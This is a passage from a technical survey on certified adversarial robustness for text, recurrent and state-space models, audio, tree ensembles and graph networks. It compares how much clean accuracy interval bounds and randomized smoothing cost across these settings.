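| SST, synonyms | Certified | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
| AG News, typos | Standard | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| AG News, typos | Adversarial | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
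| AG News, typos | Certified | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

As on images, certification accounts for most of the lost clean accuracy. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by at most 0.8 points, and certified training lowers it by another 3 to 5. Unlike on images, the certified networks are also more robust. For typos on SST, the attack missed adversarial examples for almost half of all test sentences, and the adversarially trained network's real robust accuracy was 47 points below the certified network's.

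This weakens the image comparisons' assumption that attacks give a good estimate of robust accuracy. However, the attack used here, HotFlip, was probably weaker than those used on images, and PGD's estimate came close to the exact figure on Tjeng and colleagues' small MNIST network.

### The same comparison with more data

*S-GBT* (2026) compares training methods on IMDB and on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions on ten topics with 1.4 million training examples. Again, the attacker can replace words with neighbours. The table splits the loss of clean accuracy using ATFL, the more accurate of two adversarial training methods. A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that processes text in both directions.

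| Data and network | Standard | Adversarial | IBP | Robustness cost | Certification cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 89.7 | 85.0 | 81.7 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 89.1 | 85.1 | 77.6 | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| Yahoo, convolutional | 72.6 | 72.5 | 63.1 | 0.1 | 9.4 |
| Yahoo, BiLSTM | 74.7 | 73.6 | 54.3 | 1.1 | 19.3 |

The accuracy lost to robustness almost disappears on the larger dataset, as the data explanation predicts, but the accuracy lost to certification rises. The BiLSTM also loses about twice as much accuracy to certification as the convolutional network does. Recurrent networks apply the same operations at every word, so errors in the bounds can build up along the text.

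A method that instead penalizes upper bounds on the network's derivatives kept 90.2 per cent clean accuracy on IMDB with a convolutional network. But *S-GBT* measures robustness only by accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy, so this result doesn't show that a network can be certified without losing clean accuracy.

### Recurrent and state-space models

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, explain when interval errors build up along a text. Mamba, a state-space model, keeps a memory that it updates at each word:

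new memory = a · old memory + new input

The factor a lies between 0 and 1 and applies to each memory value separately. Once IBP has intervals for a and the new input, its bounds lose no further tightness from one word to the next. The same is true of minGRU, a simplified recurrent network, and of one version of S4D, another state-space model.

Interval bounds are much looser if the update rotates the memory, because each rotated box needs a larger upright box around it. In one two-dimensional example by Xie and Alanwar, the real memory never moves more than 4.7ε from zero, but the half-width of IBP's box after t steps is 2.5ε(1.2^t − 1), or about 93ε after 20 steps. In LSTM and GRU networks, which use the old memory to compute the update, intervals can also grow while the real effect of a perturbation shrinks.

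They trained small models on IMDB, with larger sets of replacement words than Jia and colleagues used. They used two training schedules, one of 8,000 steps and one of 21,000. The longer schedule raised the perturbation size linearly and gave more weight to the loss from the bounds. All figures are percentages on 1,000 test reviews, and most are averages over three runs.

| Model | Standard, clean | First schedule, clean | First schedule, certified | Second schedule, clean | Second schedule, certified |
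|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 87.9 | 61.7 | 47.6 | 82.1 | 76.1 |
| minGRU type | 86.0 | 67.6 | 52.3 | 84.0 | 75.7 |
| S4D type | 86.8 | 64.2 | 42.5 | 81.3 | 72.4 |
| Convolutional | 89.8 | 82.3 | 52.8 | – | – |
| Average of word vectors | 85.8 | 83.4 | 59.7 | – | – |
| LSTM | 89.4 | 47.4 | 47.4 | – | – |
| GRU | 90.7 | 47.4 | 47.4 | – | – |

With standard training, IBP certified almost no reviews for any model. The certified LSTM and GRU gave every review the same label, so they were perfectly robust but useless as classifiers.

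With the same kind of bounds, the second schedule recovered 20 of the 26 points of clean accuracy that Mamba lost under the first. Poor training therefore caused most of the loss. The length of training probably mattered a lot, since all four 21,000-step schedules that Xie and Alanwar tried gave an average of at least 83 per cent clean accuracy for Mamba and minGRU on their development reviews. The averages for Mamba are uncertain. Under the second schedule, the 95 per cent interval for its clean accuracy is 75 to 90 per cent.

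On two of the three Mamba models trained with the first schedule, CROWN-IBP certified 9 per cent of reviews, compared with 46 and 51 per cent for plain IBP. CROWN-IBP's final bound was tighter, but its looser bounds for the inner layers outweighed that gain.

The certificates can also cover perturbed text placed before the review. Adding 1,024 words lowered the minGRU model's certified accuracy from 75.7 to 61.1 per cent. Two changes raised certified accuracy with the extra words to 73.8 per cent and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 83.7 per cent: training on a bound that covers any number of repetitions of the extra text, and limiting how long the model retains information. For Mamba, the same changes lowered average clean accuracy by about 10 points, although results varied widely between runs.

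### Deleting or replacing words at random

The bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP) become too loose for large pretrained language models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that IBP gave no usable certificates for BERT, a widely used model of this type. Randomized smoothing still works, but it needs noise suited to words.

One option is to delete each word with a probability of, say, 90 per cent, and let the classifier vote on many such shortened texts. If an attacker replaces r words, all of them disappear from a shortened text with probability 0.9^r, and the classifier then sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. If the winning class had a vote share of p, it therefore keeps at least

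p − (1 − 0.9^r)

With two classes and p = 0.99, the share stays above one half for up to six replaced words. With p = 0.8, the limit is three.

*AdaptDel* (2025) tests this approach on RoBERTa, another pretrained language model. The paper's certificates also cover inserted and deleted words. In the table, the radius is the average number of word changes certified, counting misclassified texts as zero. The certificates have an error rate of 5 per cent, compared with the usual 0.1 per cent on images.

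| Data | Training texts | Standard, clean | Smoothed, clean | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin, spam or not | 2,152 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 5.0 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 13,416 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 4.9 |
| IMDB, positive or negative | 22,500 | 93.5 | 88.3 | 2.4 |
| Yelp, five ratings | 585,000 | 69.3 | 58.6 | 0.8 |

Deleting words lowers accuracy most on Yelp, although that dataset has by far the most training texts. Telling a four-star review from a five-star one takes finer details, which deletion removes. A spam message repeats its clues, so a tenth of its words is usually enough to recognize it.

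Longer texts can lose a larger share of their words, so *AdaptDel* varies the deletion rate with length. Its tuned version raised the average radius on SpamAssassin from 5.0 to 12.4 and lowered clean accuracy by less than a point. On LUN the radius rose from 4.9 to 10.7, but clean accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

Replacing words with random synonyms can destroy meaning too. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER, an early method of this kind, reduced clean accuracy from 96 to 82 per cent, and attributes the drop to the noise linking unrelated words. The paper's own method instead adds noise to the network's internal representation of the text, and certified 76.5 per cent of reviews on IMDB and 90.6 per cent on Yelp. *CluCERT* (2025) applies synonym smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5, using 1,000 altered copies of each input.

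### Audio

A sound recording is a list of numbers, so Gaussian smoothing applies directly. A one-second clip at 16,000 samples per second has 16,000 values. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by about 0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1. In a ten-second clip, a perturbation with the same norm changes each value by only 0.0013, so radii aren't directly comparable between clips of different lengths.

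Most audio classifiers first convert the recording into features, such as the loudness of each pitch over time. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) points out that a certificate covers only the space where the noise is added. If the noise is added to the features, the certified radius limits changes to the features, not to the sound. On a logarithmic scale, doubling a barely audible tone changes a feature as much as doubling a loud one, so a very small change to the recording can move the features as far as the radius allows. A high certified accuracy on features may give little protection against an attacker who alters the sound.

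A speech recognizer outputs a sentence, so there is no fixed set of classes to vote on. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) reduces the problem to a yes-or-no test. The system combines the transcripts of several noisy copies of the audio into a target transcript, then checks whether the transcript of a noisy copy differs from the target by less than a chosen fraction k. If a share p of the copies pass, most noisy copies of any input within an ℓ2 radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) will also pass, as in image classification.

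This guarantees stability, not correctness. Suppose a ten-word target contains one wrong word and k is 0.25. Within the radius, most noisy transcripts differ from the target by at most two words, so they can have up to three errors. The accuracy cost is a higher word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken), because the recognizer has to transcribe noisy speech. A larger k makes the certificate easier to obtain but allows more errors, so the share of recordings certified means little unless k is also reported.

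### Decision trees and boosted ensembles

Decision trees are common for tabular data, such as medical or financial records. Columns are usually rescaled to comparable units, and the attacker can change each one by up to ε. A tree applies tests such as "is this value above 0.4?", so each leaf gives a single output for a box of inputs. To certify an input, a verifier finds every box that the perturbation can reach and checks its output. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact linear-time algorithm for a single tree.

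Boosted ensembles add the scores of many trees, which makes the exact problem NP-complete. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses a quick bound that finds each tree's worst score separately and adds them up. This bound can fail in the same way as IBP. Suppose tree A gives 2 points if x is at least 0.4 and −1 otherwise, and tree B gives 2 points if x is at most 0.6 and −1 otherwise. At x = 0.5 the total is 4. If the attacker can move x by 0.2, the worst scores add up to −2, so the bound can't certify the prediction. But no value of x is both below 0.4 and above 0.6, so the total never falls below 1.

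The error is easy to remove here because both trees are stumps, meaning they have a single split. A verifier can group stumps by column, try every threshold the attacker can reach to find the worst total for each column, and add those totals. The result is exact because the attacker can change each column independently. For larger trees, Chen and colleagues developed a method that combines trees in groups. It gave tight bounds on ensembles with hundreds of deep trees and was hundreds of times faster than an earlier exact method.

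This makes trees a useful test of the loose-bounds explanation. If training uses the exact worst case, as it can with stumps, loose bounds can't contribute to any loss of clean accuracy. The loss must come from the data, from robustness itself or from the limits of the trees and their training. Designers can also verify an ordinary ensemble without having trained it to be easy to verify, which rarely works for image networks.

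### Graphs

In a citation graph, each node is a paper, each link is a citation, and each node's attributes record which words the paper contains. A graph network predicts a paper's topic from its own attributes and those of nearby papers. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) considers an attacker who can add or remove words in the paper being classified and its neighbourhood, up to 12 in total and no more than 1 per cent of the vocabulary in any one paper.

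The certificate uses a convex relaxation like COAP's. Treating the attributes as continuous values does not loosen it, since the relaxed problem always has a worst case in which every word is either present or absent. The only looseness comes from the ReLUs, and the network has just one hidden layer, with 32 neurons for each node. Even with standard training, the method proved at least 70 per cent of nodes either robust or not robust.

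Training used the labels of 10 per cent of the nodes. The table gives clean accuracy on the other nodes, in per cent, and the share of all nodes whose prediction provably can't change.

| Data | Standard, clean | Robust training, clean | Standard, provably stable | Robust training, provably stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 67 | 68 | 17 | 76 |
| Cora-ML | 83 | 83 | 54 | 91 |
| PubMed | 86 | 86 | 15 | 63 |

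Clean accuracy didn't fall on any of the three graphs. The last two columns include stable predictions that are wrong, so they aren't certified accuracy. Together with the clean accuracies, they imply a certified accuracy after robust training of about 47 to 71 per cent on Citeseer, 76 to 85 on Cora-ML and 49 to 63 on PubMed.

Zügner and Günnemann achieved part of this success by also training the network to be stable on unlabelled nodes. Without this, 54 per cent of Citeseer's nodes were provably stable instead of 76 per cent, but clean accuracy was the same. Training for stability under 48 changes instead of 12 lowered clean accuracy on Citeseer by only 2 points.

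An attacker may also add or remove links. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) certifies a class of models against such changes, and the certificates are exact in many cases. Its robust training method also raised the number of certified nodes while keeping or improving clean accuracy.

Smoothing a graph means adding and removing links or attributes at random. The Cora-ML graph has 2,995 nodes and 8,416 links, but almost 4.5 million pairs of nodes. If the noise changed 1 per cent of all pairs, it would delete about 84 real links and add about 45,000 false ones. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann, 2020) avoids this by using separate probabilities for additions and deletions, and the computation its certificate requires doesn't grow with the size of the graph. With the same certificate, a newer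 network called GCORN has higher certified accuracy than a standard graph network on Cora at every radius tested, according to *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026).

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) considers an attacker who changes the training data. The defence splits the data into k parts, trains one network on each and has the networks vote, so one poisoned label can affect only one vote. If the vote is 60 to 40, nine poisoned labels can't change the result. Splitting the data into 100 parts left each network with so few labels that clean accuracy on Cora-ML fell to just over 20 per cent. Using the unlabelled nodes as well raised it to between 70 and 80 per cent.

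### What accounts for the differences

Training set size does little to explain the differences in accuracy loss. With the methods in the tables, clean accuracy fell by no more than a quarter of a point on Citeseer (about 330 labelled nodes) and SpamAssassin (about 2,150 training messages). It fell by about 10 points or more on Yelp and Yahoo, which have hundreds of times as many examples. A model trained on a small dataset can therefore be certified with little loss of clean accuracy, though the datasets differ in too many other ways to show that extra data is useless.

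Tightness matters more, at least for interval bounds. On Yahoo, the BiLSTM and the convolutional network had the same data and replacement words, but the BiLSTM lost twice as much accuracy to certification. The graph networks, which had one small hidden layer and a fairly tight relaxation, lost none. Training matters too, since it recovered 20 points for Mamba.

Smoothing reduces accuracy by 0.2 points on SpamAssassin and 10.7 on Yelp. Tightness can't explain the difference, because smoothing doesn't depend on bounds inside the network. The tasks differ in how much evidence for the label remains after the noise is added, so the size of a perturbation is hard to judge without knowing the task. Deleting 90 per cent of the words is a mild change for a spam filter but a severe one for a model that predicts ratings on a five-star scale. Similarly, noise that leaves a ship recognizable in an image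 can make a cat look like a dog.
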